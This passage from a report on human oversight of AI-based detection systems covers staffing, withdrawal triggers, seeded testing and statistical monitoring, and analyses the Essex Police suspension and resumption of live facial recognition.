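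The Lawyers' Committee also recommends that cancellations appear automatically in the police dispatch system and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending officers. This would probably have worked at Kenwood even if the principal had still missed the message, as long as the caller mentioned the alert. The check could slightly delay the response to a real gun, so dispatchers would need to see the status immediately, without phoning the school.

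### A camera policy that lists who may watch

San Francisco International Airport's *Surveillance Technology Policy* (2024) covers security cameras in the airport's public areas. City law requires such a policy, but the Board of Supervisors had not yet approved this version. The policy lists the job titles that may use the system, including emergency dispatchers, security analysts and their supervisors. It also requires training in how to operate the system, in permitted and prohibited uses, and in data security.

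The policy gives much less detail about staffing. Live monitoring is the first authorised use on its list, but the policy does not specify how many staff work each shift, how many cameras each person watches or how long anyone may spend at the screen. Fifty cameras at the airport's rail station send video to seven workstations. If one person sat at each workstation, each would have about seven of those cameras to watch, but the policy does not specify how many workstations are staffed. The airport's software is also meant to help manage several alarms at once, but the policy does not specify how many people would deal with them.

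The policy's comments on staff mainly concern savings. Because the cameras record continuously, the airport does not need full-time staff to review footage of an incident later. That is reasonable for recordings, which can wait, but not for live monitoring. The policy also lists a reduced need for patrols as a benefit, although patrols would be an obvious fallback if the cameras failed.

The law behind the policy aims mainly to protect privacy and civil liberties, so it makes sense that the document focuses on who may watch. The airport may also keep staffing figures confidential because an intruder could use them. But a city that approves cameras because they improve safety has good reason to ask, at least in private, how many people will monitor them.

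### What to document

The provider should describe the people in its own tests. If human reviewers contributed to a published accuracy figure, the reader needs to know how many there were, how long they had for each alert and what else they were doing. The deployer has to supply the rest. This example is for the control room with 120 alerts an hour, and its entries are invented.

| Item | Example entry |
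|---|---|
| Staff per shift | Three operators at their screens, plus cover for breaks |
| Load per person | 40 alerts an hour on average, 60 cameras |
| Checking time | 45 seconds on average, measured on 200 live alerts |
| Time on task | One hour at the alert screen, then other duties; reviewed against seeded tests |
| Training | 50 recorded alerts with known answers before the first shift and every six months; names, dates and scores on file |
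| Authority to overrule | Any operator may cancel an alert; only the duty supervisor may reopen it |
| Handover | Cancellations go to everyone who received the alert and to the police dispatcher; open alerts pass by name at shift change |

The training exercise can also show how long people take to check an alert, although they may work faster or more carefully when they know it is a test. The recorded alerts should cover the conditions in which the detector does badly at that site, such as dusk or rain. They should also include some cancelled alerts, so that trainees practise finding the cancellation on the device they will use. A score is only a rough guide to one person's ability. A trainee who gets 45 of 50 right could have a true accuracy of about 79% to 96%.

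The deployer should also decide the minimum number of operators it needs on shift to rely on the system. If one of the three operators in the example goes home ill, occupancy rises from 50% to 75% and the average wait from 7 seconds to 58. The supervisor needs to know beforehand whether that is still acceptable, because staff will be too busy to work it out during the shift.

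## When should the system be withdrawn, and who decides?

Withdrawal can apply to one alert, to a shift or site, or to all use. The operator needs the authority to reject an alert within seconds, and a supervisor on duty needs the authority to pause the system within minutes. A senior manager can take days or weeks to decide whether to end its use, as long as staff aren't relying on it in the meantime. These decisions are easier to make and defend if the deployer has written down in advance what should trigger them.

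### One alert, one site or for good

| Decision | Who needs the authority | How fast | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject one output | The operator who checks it | Seconds | An operator cancels an alert for an umbrella |
| Pause use on a shift or at a site | The supervisor on duty | Minutes | A supervisor stops relying on a camera when fog hides the fence |
| End use for a task or altogether | A senior manager, with technical and legal advice | Days or weeks | A school system ends its contract after repeated misses |

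The Home Office's *Live Facial Recognition Standard Operating Procedures* (2026), written for immigration enforcement at UK ports, divide authority in a similar way. The officer who would approach a passenger makes the final decision on each match, so an alert never leads automatically to a stop. The operator at the screen logs every alert and must report any concerns about the system to the Silver Commander, who runs the deployment and can suspend or terminate it at will. Starting a deployment is harder, since it requires written authority, which lasts three days at most, and a director can veto it. This imbalance makes sense because a commander can quickly reverse a mistaken pause but can't undo a wrongful detention.

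Surrey Police's *Policy for the Overt Deployment of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, which also covers Sussex, gives its Silver Commander the same freedom to stop. The reasons it lists include crowds that hide faces from the camera, bad weather or light, and events that draw officers elsewhere. Both forces' procedures rely on the commander's judgment instead of a fixed number of errors. A commander can easily see rain, but will find it much harder to judge whether nine false alerts by mid-afternoon are due to chance or a fault.

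The AI Act makes the deployer, as an organisation, responsible for suspending a risky system, so the deployer has to assign that responsibility to a role that somebody fills on every shift. A supervisor who has to wake a manager before suspending the system will probably wait too long.

Ending use of a system altogether takes more work than switching it off. *AI Debris* (2026) points out that biased decisions and dependence on a system can outlast it. For example, a false face match may still be in a police file after the cameras have gone, so someone has to trace and correct the affected records. The deployer may also have no choice about the timing. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how companies that host AI models can slow or suspend a customer's access, or retire a model version with notice. A security team that uses such a model to sort its alerts needs a fallback that works without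 the provider.

### Triggers to write down

A document can set at least six kinds of trigger. The rules in this table are invented.

| Trigger | Example of a rule | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions outside the tested range | The far marker post is no longer visible | Pause that camera until the post is visible |
| Errors above a limit | 10 or more false alerts in a day | Pause the system and look for the cause |
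| Software or camera change | New detector version, new lens or moved camera | Pause until the system passes a retest |
| Missing staff | Fewer than two trained operators on shift | Send alerts to another control room, or pause |
| Serious incident | Police detain someone because of a false alert | Pause at every site that uses the same procedure |
| Expired validation | No full site test in the past 12 months | Pause on the expiry date |

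*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes certificates for high-risk AI that could also be revoked if the original evidence turned out to be inaccurate or incomplete. For instance, a deployer might learn that the provider left blurred images out of its test, which would cast doubt on the published hit rate even though nothing at the site had changed.

Pausing the system for every software change would be excessive. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes matching the response to the size of the change and to how much the evidence depends on the changed component. If a test result depends critically on that component, a major change makes the result invalid, a minor change requires a retest, and a patch requires someone to confirm that the result still holds. A new detection model would therefore invalidate the measured hit rate, but a new font on the alert screen would not. Many small patches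 could add up to a large change without triggering a retest, so Srivastava advises organisations to set a limit on cumulative changes. Nobody has yet tested the scheme in practice.

Some software updates also require changes to stored data. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, explains that each face recognition algorithm uses its own templates, which are the numerical descriptions of faces that it compares. A force that changes its algorithm must generate new templates from the original watchlist photographs.

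An expiry date is useful because use stops unless somebody renews it. US rules on radioactive material show how a manufacturer's document can set how often checks happen. CustomsMobile's *Maintenance and testing* reproduces a rule that licensees must test their security equipment as often as the manufacturer suggests, or at least annually if it suggests nothing. A stricter rule, reproduced by FindLaw, covers intrusion alarms in unoccupied areas that hold nuclear material. Staff must test these alarms at the start and end of each period of use, and at least every seven days. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes revising the agency's security rules, so these details could change.

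### An unusual number of false alerts

The face search system in the earlier example raises an average of 4 false alerts a day among 20,000 passers-by. If the alerts are independent and the average stays the same, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of exactly k false alerts is then:

e⁻⁴ × 4ᵏ ÷ k!

If nothing had changed, the chance of ten or more false alerts in a day would be about 0.8%, so ten is a reasonable point at which to pause the system and look for a cause.

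The limit has to match the size of the crowd. If 40,000 people walk past, the expected number of false alerts doubles to 8, and there will be 10 or more on about 28% of days. Alerts may also come in clusters, as they did in the Corsight test. If everyone who sets off the system does so twice in a day, the average can still be 4, but there will be 10 or more alerts on about 5% of days. The deployer can allow for clusters by counting people instead of alerts, or by setting the limit from its own past counts.

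*Key performance metrics* (College of Policing, 2022) gives a national police guideline of fewer than 1 false alert per 1,000 people. A force can use this figure to decide whether the number of errors is tolerable, but the site's own limit is better for noticing that something has changed. A system that normally raises 4 false alerts among 20,000 people could get nearly five times worse without breaching the national guideline.

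### Repeated checks and slow drift

When a site averages 4 false alerts a day, a daily limit of 10 has a 0.8% chance of causing a false stop on any given day. A site that checks the limit every day can expect about three false stops a year, and has about a 95% chance of at least one. Raising the limit to 12 reduces false stops to about one every three years, but makes real changes harder to detect. If the average rises to 6 false alerts a day, a limit of 10 takes about 12 days on average to trigger a stop, and a limit of 12 takes about 50.

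Staff may not notice such a rise themselves. The FDA's draft guidance warns that the performance of AI-enabled medical devices can degrade as patients or input data change. Users are less likely to notice this if the process is highly automated, or if one professional uses the output and another follows up the case. A control-room operator is in a similar position if officers never report back on what they find.

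A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, can detect slow drift because it combines evidence from several days. Each day, staff add the number of false alerts to a running total and subtract a reference value, here 5. If the result is below zero, they reset it to zero:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + today's count − 5)

The reference value lies between the normal average of 4 and the average of 6 that the site wants to detect. The site pauses the system when the total reaches 10.

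| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alerts | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Running total | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 10 |

No single day in this example reaches the daily limit of 10, but the running total triggers a pause on day 9. With these settings, the chart produces a false stop about once every 420 days and detects a rise from 4 to 6 in about 10 days on average. The simple limit of 10 produces a false stop about once every 123 days and takes slightly longer to detect the same rise.

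A daily limit is still better than a chart at catching sudden failures. If the average jumped to 12 false alerts a day, a limit of 10 would trigger on the first day about three times in four, while a chart starting from zero would trigger that day less than one time in four. A site can use both, but it will have a few more false stops.

### Why misses need seeded tests

Misses are harder to count than false alerts because they usually go unseen. If a school's gun detector became half as good at finding guns, the staff would probably not find out until someone brought a gun in.

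A lack of alerts can sometimes indicate a failure. At a site that averages 4 false alerts a day, two days in a row without any would happen by chance only about once in 3,000 pairs of days, so a camera or connection has probably failed. But a detector can also keep raising its usual number of false alerts while missing real cases.

The College of Policing states that a force can measure a live system's hit rate only by seeding it with known people. British Transport Police (2026) put officers and staff who volunteer on a test list called the "Blue Watchlist". The volunteers walk past the cameras at the start of a deployment, and the force compares the number of passes with the number of alerts. The result applies to the conditions at that time, so a test at noon provides little evidence about how the system performs at dusk.

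Suppose a provider claims a hit rate of 90% and a site runs 20 independent seeded tests. If the claim is true, the system will detect 18 on average, and 14 or fewer only about 1% of the time, so a result of 14 or fewer would be a sensible trigger for withdrawal. With that trigger, a site that ran 20 tests a week would withdraw the system by mistake about once every 89 weeks.

Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. If the hit rate has fallen to 75%, the system will still detect at least 15 of the 20 cases about 62% of the time. The test is better at catching large drops, and a fall to 60% would trigger withdrawal about 87% of the time. To catch smaller drops, the site can combine results over several weeks or keep a cumulative-sum chart of misses.

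The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, so they should involve different people. It also assumes that staff decide on the number of tests before they start. If staff keep adding tests until the score looks acceptable, the 1% figure no longer applies.

The result also depends on where the test case enters the system:

| Test case | What it tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A volunteer carries a replica weapon past the camera | Camera, software and operator | Weapons and conditions unlike those in the test |
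| Software receives a recorded image of a weapon | Software and operator | A dirty lens or badly aimed camera |
| A prepared alert appears on the operator's screen | Operator | A detector that has stopped finding weapons |

The first test is the most complete and the most dangerous, so a school should run it when the building is empty and after telling the police. For the other two, the provider should make sure a test alert can't leave the control room. An unmarked test image that reached a principal's phone could set off the same kind of police response as the alert at Kenwood High School.

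### Artificial threats in airport X-ray images

Airports have long used seeded tests, in a practice called threat image projection. Their screening machines usually add pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the scans of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether it was artificial. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image. Giving screeners more threats to find also helps because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see.

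Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 100 tests per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, as long as the average hit rate was below 90%. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between screeners and the rest is measurement error. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if a poor score has consequences for the individual, which took 214 tests on average to reach.

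Airports often already have rules for withdrawing and reinstating people. Screeners who score below a set limit may have to retrain and pass a new certification before they resume screening. A control room that did the same would need a long time to collect enough test results. If an operator checks 40 alerts an hour and 3% are artificial, collecting 100 tests takes about 83 hours at the screen.

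Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to take real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did better on the artificial images also did better on the covert tests, and their odds of finding the item rose by nearly half for each standard deviation in their artificial-image score. But screeners found only 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than on the artificial images. A screener who finds 90% of artificial threats will therefore probably find fewer than 90% of real ones.

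Artificial images can be too easy. In an earlier study that the paper cites, screeners judged about a third of the images unrealistic. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, scores rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners improved or came to recognise the images. As more screeners approached a perfect score, it became harder to tell good ones from very good ones. By the last six months, a reliability of 0.7 required 189 tests. The paper recommends replacing the easiest images as the average hit rate approaches 90%.

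The evidence comes from one airport and concerns human screeners, since the machines in the study had no automated explosive detection. It still supports using seeded tests in control rooms to compare performance over time. It gives less support to treating the test score as the hit rate for real threats, so a site should base its limit on its own earlier results from tests of similar difficulty.

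### What an aircraft may fly without

Airlines use a detailed system to decide whether to fly with broken equipment. *CS-MMEL Issue 2*, from the EU's aviation regulator EASA, describes a master minimum equipment list, which names items that may be out of order if the crew meets certain conditions and the aircraft remains acceptably safe. The company responsible for the design writes the list, and the regulator approves it. The list leaves out obviously essential parts such as wings. Each airline bases its own list on the master list, much as a deployer could adapt a provider's instructions to its site.

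The format in EASA's guidance has columns for the item, the time allowed for repair, the number installed, the number required for departure, and any remarks or exceptions. Aviatize's *Master MEL and CDL*, a trade glossary, lists 3, 10 and 120 days among the standard repair intervals. EASA's definition of "inoperative" covers equipment that works inconsistently as well as equipment that has stopped working. Crew may use a substitute procedure only if the change in their workload and training is acceptable. EASA also requires a safety justification for every item.

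A control room could use the same format. These entries are invented:

| Item | Installed | Required | Time limit | Conditions until it is restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence cameras | 12 | 11 | 10 days | A guard passes the uncovered section every 30 minutes |
| Trained operators | 3 | 2 | End of the shift | Reception takes the control room's phone calls |
| Automatic link that sends cancellations to police | 1 | 0 | 3 days | The supervisor phones the dispatcher about every cancellation |
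| Valid site test | 1 | 1 | None | Pause the system |

This approach gives a supervisor options between normal operation and a full shutdown, and the time limit prevents a temporary arrangement from becoming permanent. The list should also rule out dangerous combinations. The site may be able to run without one camera or one operator, but not without both if the remaining operators are too busy to direct the guard.

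The comparison with aviation has two weaknesses. First, a mechanic can often test a part and find that it is broken, but a detector that misses weapons may look exactly like one with nothing to find, so the list has to be combined with seeded tests. Second, a school or warehouse still needs protection while its detector is off, whereas an airline can ground an unsafe aircraft.

### Fallback and return to use

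US nuclear plants must be able to detect threats at all times, under a rule published by eCFR, the online code of federal regulations. Another rule, on radioactive material and reproduced by FindLaw, requires licensees to plan for a loss of their main power source by either keeping monitoring going or providing an alarm and a response. Under both rules, the site must still be able to detect intruders if a particular device fails.

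A control room's fallback plan should specify who takes over, where they go, how soon they can start and how long they can continue. Two guards may be able to patrol a fence for one night but not for a month. If the deployer cut patrols when it bought the cameras, it may no longer have the guards. The supervisor must also tell everyone who normally receives alerts, including the police dispatcher, that the system is off, and assign any alerts that are still open.

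The evidence needed to resume depends on why the system stopped. If fog caused the pause, the supervisor can restart the system when the far marker post is visible again. After a software change or an unexplained rise in errors, the deployer needs to find the cause, fix it and retest. Srivastava recommends that someone independent carry out the retest, against a limit fixed beforehand. This protects the result from the influence of staff who are keen to restart the system.

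That limit can be hard to meet. To show with 95% confidence that the hit rate is above 90%, a site needs 29 detections in 29 tests, and even a system with a true hit rate of 95% would achieve this only about 23% of the time. It would be more practical to resume use after at least 87 detections in 100 tests. That result would show with 95% confidence that the hit rate is above 80%, and a system with a true hit rate of 90% would pass about 88% of the time.

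A site that can't run 100 tests at once could resume with restrictions, for example by keeping the patrols until it has enough results. The restriction has to address the original problem. Srivastava points out that using a system less reduces the scale of a risk but doesn't stop the system from causing harm in the same way. If a false gun alert has led police to detain a student, running the detector at fewer schools would only expose fewer students to the same mistake. Requiring a safety officer to confirm each alert before anyone calls the police would address the mistake.

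### Stopping too soon and too late

Fire alarms show how long people can tolerate a high rate of false alerts. The London Fire Brigade has tried since 2005 to reduce false calls from automatic alarms, but it attended 21% more of them a year in 2019–2022 than in 2015–2018. In 2023/24 automatic alarms produced 52,000 calls, 40% of the incidents it attended, according to a London Fire Brigade notice. Fewer than 1% of the calls from non-residential buildings were for fires, and the brigade changed its policy on attending them. It had reason to be cautious because a few of the alarms were real, but delaying the change used up crews' time for years. Delay also risks the cry-wolf effect, which *Automation Reliability, Human–Machine System Performance, and Operator Compliance* (Huegli, 2021) links to frequent false alarms.

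Stopping a system too readily can also do harm, because the fallback may perform worse. Suppose a fence detector finds 90% of intruders and the fallback patrol finds 40%. Three needless two-day pauses a year would reduce the average hit rate from 90% to about 89.2%. If the detector's hit rate instead fell to 60% and nobody noticed for three months, the average would be about 82.5%. The late response would lower the average about nine times as much as the pauses. But if each pause lasted three weeks, the pauses would lower it more, so a quick retest matters as much as a well-chosen limit for stopping.

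Even at 60%, the detector is better than the patrol, so switching it off while waiting for a repair would make the site less safe. The deployer should keep the alerts, add the patrol and stop treating the absence of an alert as evidence that the fence is clear. If the detector and the patrol miss intruders independently, together they will find 76% of them. Keeping the alerts and adding a patrol works when a detector misses too much. If the problem is false alerts that bring armed police to a school, the deployer needs to stop those alerts from reaching people who might call the police.

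Staff can lose faith in a withdrawal trigger, as they can in any alarm. If most pauses reveal nothing wrong, supervisors may start to delay them or explain them away. The deployer should record the findings from each pause and adjust limits that often stop the system needlessly, but it shouldn't adjust them during a pause, when the pressure to restart is greatest.

Staff who usually work with the detector may also be out of practice at watching the cameras or patrolling without it. Conklin and colleagues propose that submarine crews review more alerts directly in quiet periods to maintain their skills. A control room could run its fallback for a quiet hour each month, with the detector still recording in the background. Staff would practise the handover and could then check the recording for what they missed.

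## What did the suspension of facial recognition in Essex show?

Essex Police stopped using live facial recognition on 26 August 2025, after about a year of regular use, and started again in April 2026. The force had good evidence that the system's alerts were usually right, but little evidence about how many people on its watchlists the system missed until University of Cambridge researchers tested it and found that it missed about half. The system also recognised Black people more often than white people.

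### The evidence before the first deployment

The force bought the system, which uses an algorithm from the Israeli company Corsight, from Digital Barriers. The fullest account is *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), written by the officer who authorises deployments. British public bodies use such assessments to show that they have considered how a policy affects different groups. No national standard existed for testing these systems, so the force asked its supplier for independent evidence and received two American results from 2022.

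NIST had measured how often the algorithm wrongly matched two different people. At a setting that gave white men a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, the rate was about 1 in 2,000 for white women and 1 in 900 for Black women. According to the assessment, no other algorithm in the test had a smaller gap. But no police force could use that setting on a street. If software compares each passer-by with 2,000 photographs, and each comparison has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false match, about 86% of passers-by will set off a false alert. Essex Police needed a much stricter setting, and NIST's figures don't show how the groups compare there, or how often the algorithm fails to match two photos of the same person.

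The second result, from a test by the US Department of Homeland Security, did cover misses. The algorithm identified 99.8% of people overall and more than 99.3% in every skin-tone group. When a system misses so few people in every group, its miss rates can differ only slightly between groups.

In July 2024 the force ran a two-day acceptance test with officers of different ages, sexes and ethnic backgrounds. The system raised no false alerts at a threshold of 45, but the force chose 55 to reduce the risk further. Jennings doesn't state how many officers took part or what share of them the system recognised.

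### Warnings in the first year

The first false alert came in Southend on 19 October 2024, when the cameras scanned 39,401 faces against a watchlist of 1,322. The system raised five alerts, and one led an officer to approach the wrong person. Someone had loaded a thumbnail instead of the original photograph. The force and Corsight changed the settings so that the software would reject thumbnails.

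The force also replayed the footage at a threshold of 40. The software raised alerts for the same five people and four more. Those four appeared to be on the watchlist, although the comparison was not conclusive. If they were on it, the live system had recognised only four of at least eight listed people. The force took this as a sign that the software was working as it should. Eight people are too few for a precise estimate, and the true hit rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 84%, but the result was a good reason to measure it properly.

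Public attention focused on false alerts. In early 2025 Essex Police reported one false match in 383,356 attempts, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers*. That is an excellent record, but it doesn't measure how often the system missed people it should have flagged.

Campaigners attacked the evidence in May 2025, after obtaining an earlier version of the equality assessment through a freedom of information request. Computer Weekly reported that in that version the force said it would set the threshold "at 0.6 or above" to make false alert rates fair across groups. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* explains that the figure came from the National Physical Laboratory's test of NEC software, which other forces used. Essex was running Corsight's software, so its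 assessment justified the threshold with another product's results. The force was also using a lower threshold than the assessment said, at 55, or 0.55 on the same scale.

Big Brother Watch's *Essex Police did not conduct “detailed” testing of facial recognition* (2025) made the broader complaint that the force had done no "formal or detailed" testing. This was fair for the period before the first deployment, since a two-day test with no published hit rate is hardly detailed. But by May 2025, the Cambridge researchers had already run their experiment.

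### Two tests of the same algorithm

In the Cambridge study by Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey, 188 actors walked past cameras on marked police vans during a live deployment in Chelmsford. The National Physical Laboratory instead ran Corsight's software on its own street recordings from 2022.

| | Cambridge | National Physical Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Essex Police vans in Chelmsford, February 2025 | Recordings from London and Cardiff, 2022 |
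| Hit rate at threshold 55 | 50.7% | 89% |
| Black and white participants | About 10 percentage points higher for Black participants; statistically significant | 91% and 88%; not statistically significant |
| Men and women | Higher for men | 90% and 88%; not statistically significant |
| False identifications | Six, four of them involving Black participants | Seven at threshold 55, from a Black woman, a Black man and an Asian man |

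The Cambridge figures come from Jennings, Biometric Update and two news reports (Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* and Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*).

The laboratory also used its results with 180,000 photographs to estimate a false alert rate of 1 in 57,000 for a watchlist of 1,800. The Essex watchlists were close to that size, averaging about 2,000 photographs.

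Test conditions probably explain much of the gap between the two hit rates, because the laboratory used same-day photographs and tested in sunny weather. Even so, its hit rate ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% at Piccadilly Circus. The Chelmsford result came from the force's own vans, so a manager in Essex should give it more weight.

Before the pause, the force recorded 350 correct alerts in 76 deployments. If the system recognised 89% of listed people, it missed about 40 in those deployments; if it recognised 51%, it missed about 340.

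### Why people read the results differently

The force told its ethics committee that the two studies had produced different results and recommendations, according to minutes from ecda, Essex's data analytics centre. Their findings on ethnicity may be closer than they look. If something about the algorithm multiplied the odds of recognising a Black person by 1.5, the hit rate could rise from 45% to 55% in difficult conditions, but only from 88% to about 92% in easy ones. The same effect could therefore have produced a gap of about ten points in Chelmsford and three in the laboratory's recordings, where it would be harder to detect.

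Another, less troubling explanation for the laboratory's gap is that more Black volunteers attended the Piccadilly Circus session, when the system performed best. But the results don't rule out a real difference, because the margins of error allow for a hit rate among Black people anywhere from 1 percentage point lower than among white people to 7 points higher.

Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* is too reassuring about false alerts. It states that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification. But four of the six false identifications in the Cambridge study were of Black people, a result the report called suggestive rather than conclusive but "unlikely to be due to chance alone", according to Briefly. Black participants made up 24% of the observations, so chance alone would produce four or more out of six about 3% of the time. The laboratory had too few false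 alerts at threshold 55 to compare groups, but it found a statistically significant difference at threshold 50.

### People on and off the watchlist

A higher hit rate for Black people makes Black suspects on the watchlist more likely to be arrested than white suspects. If 100 Black and 100 white suspects walked past the cameras, police might find 55 of the Black suspects and 45 of the white suspects. Bland told Wilding and Booth that this warranted further investigation. The watchlists also include missing people at risk of harm, so the same difference would make a missing white child less likely to be found.

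The false alert rate is what matters for someone who isn't on the list. Wilding and Booth open their report by saying the cameras were more likely to "target" Black people, which could make readers think the main finding applied to every passer-by.

The force examined its past alerts, interventions and arrests and found no disparity between groups. That check could not have revealed the problem Cambridge found, because there is no record of the people the system misses. The force also doesn't usually record the ethnic make-up of its watchlists, so it can't compare the people it found with the people it was looking for. The quarterly reviews of alerts that Cambridge recommended have the same weakness. Only a seeded test, in which people known to be on the watchlist walk past the cameras, can measure how often the system misses people from each group.

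### Three false alerts and a pause

In August 2025 the system raised three false alerts in nine days:

| Date | Watchlist image | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | 1.9 kilobytes | The software should have rejected the image but matched it |
| 23 August | 9 kilobytes | The match scored 55.19, just above the threshold, and the two people looked alike |
| 26 August | 216 kilobytes, side view of a missing child | The match scored 75.46, and the two people looked alike |

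The first alert suggests that the fix from October 2024 had not worked, or had stopped working, and that nobody had noticed.

On its website, Essex Police attributes all the false alerts to poor-quality images. That explanation fits the first alert well. The third alert involved a side view, which is also a poor image for face matching, but the file was more than twice the recommended size, so a filter for small files would have accepted it. A threshold of 60 or even 70 would not have stopped that alert either. False alerts in the laboratory's test scored no higher than 61, but the test used police custody photographs, so it was a poor guide to pictures of missing children.

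The force stopped deployments on 26 August. Jennings gives the false alerts as a reason, while *Live Facial Recognition* gives the Cambridge results and the wait for the laboratory's report. Both probably contributed. The public found out in March 2026, when the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published an audit it had carried out in November. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) states that the force had stopped before the audit, after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks, though some later coverage gave the audit as the reason.

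The regulator found a "reasonable" level of assurance that the force's live facial recognition complied with data protection law, according to Biometric Update. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that it also told the force to reduce the risks before deploying the technology again. Sky News' *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras* (2026) quotes the regulator's advice that all forces should routinely test for bias from the technology, the training data or the watchlist.

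Campaigners wanted more than better testing. Big Brother Watch (2026) called the case a "fiasco", accused the force of accepting the supplier's claims at face value, and noted that Cambridge had found no noticeable effect on crime. Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group, described the case as a wake-up call for the government and police, and warned that people would continue to be wrongly identified. The Essex evidence supports the complaint about the supplier's claims better than the warning about misidentification, since the force recorded only four false alerts among about 2.6 million faces. The force told Wilding and Booth that it had revised its policies and was confident it could resume using facial recognition.

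### Why the threshold stayed at 55

Cambridge suggested that the force could safely lower the threshold and recognise more people. The force asked Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, to help interpret the two studies. Taylor advised against a threshold below 50 without an exceptional need, and against one above 55 because the system would miss more offenders. The force could use 51, but Taylor doubted that 1.7% more identifications would justify 0.23% more false alarms.

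The 0.23% increase matches the laboratory's results only for a watchlist of 180,000, about 90 times as long as a typical Essex list. For a list of 2,000 photographs, the increase would be about 0.0026%, or one extra false alert for every 39,000 people. The advice is still sound if the laboratory's other figures apply in Essex. Among the 353,000 faces the force scanned after it resumed, a threshold of 51 would have added about nine false alerts and only three correct ones. But if the true hit rate is closer to 51%, a lower threshold might find many more people, as the replay of the Southend footage suggested.

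The length of the watchlist also affected whether the laboratory judged the system fair. At threshold 50 with 18,000 photographs, the laboratory considered the system unfair because the estimated false alert rate for Black women was above the national guideline of 1 in 1,000. With 1,800 photographs, the estimate fell to about 1 in 3,700, and it considered both 50 and 45 acceptable. The force's explanation lists only 55, 60 and 65 as fair settings, so readers can't tell that the laboratory's criteria allowed a lower threshold for lists about as long as those in Essex.

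The ethics committee advised the force to use both studies and not favour either. Keeping the threshold at 55 was defensible, but Cambridge had found that at that setting the system missed half of the people on the list.

### The return to use

Before restarting, the force and its supplier changed several settings. The software now rejects watchlist pictures with faces less than 100 pixels wide, and it matches a live face only once it reaches 60 pixels, up from 50. Corsight also reported that it had reduced the difference in hit rates between groups. A revised procedure from Essex Police (2026), dated 2 April, added quarterly reviews.

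By late July the force had scanned 353,000 faces in 22 deployments. These produced 173 alerts, 143 interventions, 57 arrests and no false alerts, according to a company announcement reported in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. The lack of false alerts is encouraging, but 30 alerts led to no intervention, so officers may never have confirmed who those people were. In one deployment the force recorded no incorrect alerts but one incorrect intervention, which could mean officers stopped the wrong person after a correct alert.

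These results also can't show whether the system now misses fewer people. It raised 3.6 times as many alerts per face as before the pause, but a hit rate of 51% could at most double, so the crowds or the watchlists must have changed too. Repeating the Chelmsford experiment would show how much the software has improved. The force has meanwhile extended its plans, and Kent Police has published a joint policy that covers use of the system in both counties.

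### What better documents would have changed

About 99% of alerts before the suspension were correct by the force's own count, so operators had good reason to take an alert seriously. They had less reason to trust their own check of the images, because at least three of the four false alerts got past it and led officers to approach or stop someone. Managers could not have known from the supplier's evidence how often the system would miss people on an Essex street.

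The most important missing item was the hit rate at threshold 55 on the force's own cameras. A form with a space for it would have shown in July 2024 that nobody had measured it. A test with twenty volunteers, each walking past once, could have distinguished a hit rate of 51% from one of 89% about 98% of the time. Finding a ten-point difference between two groups takes nearly 400 people in each. But a hit rate near 50% in the small test would have given the force a reason to commission a larger one before the first deployment instead of six months after it.

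The force's published figures still need checking. Its website gives 108,000 faces for the 76 deployments before the pause, while Jennings gives 2,586,230. The larger number is more plausible because a single day in Southend produced 39,401. The website also equates a false alert rate of 0.2% with 1 in 57,000, when 0.2% is 1 in 500.

Neither account of the pause mentions a withdrawal trigger set in advance, so the decision to stop seems to have been a judgment made at the time. The April 2026 procedure requires operators to report performance concerns to the commander, and it uses the national guideline of 1 false alert per 1,000 faces. Before the pause, the force recorded about 1 per 650,000, so the false alert rate could rise about 650-fold without exceeding the guideline.

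Much tighter rules would have been practical. With a rule to pause whenever a fault it had fixed came back, the force would have paused on 18 August. With a rule to pause after two false alerts in a month, it would have paused on 23 August. Under either rule, officers would not have stopped the person the system mistook for a missing child. The force would also need a minimum hit rate and regular seeded tests to detect misses, which neither rule would have revealed.

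## Can the card of a general-purpose model tell an operator when to rely on it?

The card of a general-purpose model can warn operators about some kinds of mistake, but it can't show how often the product they are using will be wrong. Essex Police's supplier at least had test results for face recognition. The developer of a large language model doesn't know whether a customer will use it to sort intrusion alerts, summarise incident reports or describe camera footage, or what instructions, tools and data the customer will connect to it.

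### What developers report at release

System cards focus on a model's capabilities and the serious harm it might cause, and some developers also publish separate risk reports. In one, Anthropic argues that there is little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 acting on its own in ways that would contribute significantly to a catastrophe. Regulators have good reason to want that assessment, but a security analyst can't use it to estimate how many of a night's 200 alerts the model will misjudge, because a model that never causes a catastrophe could still misjudge 20 of them.

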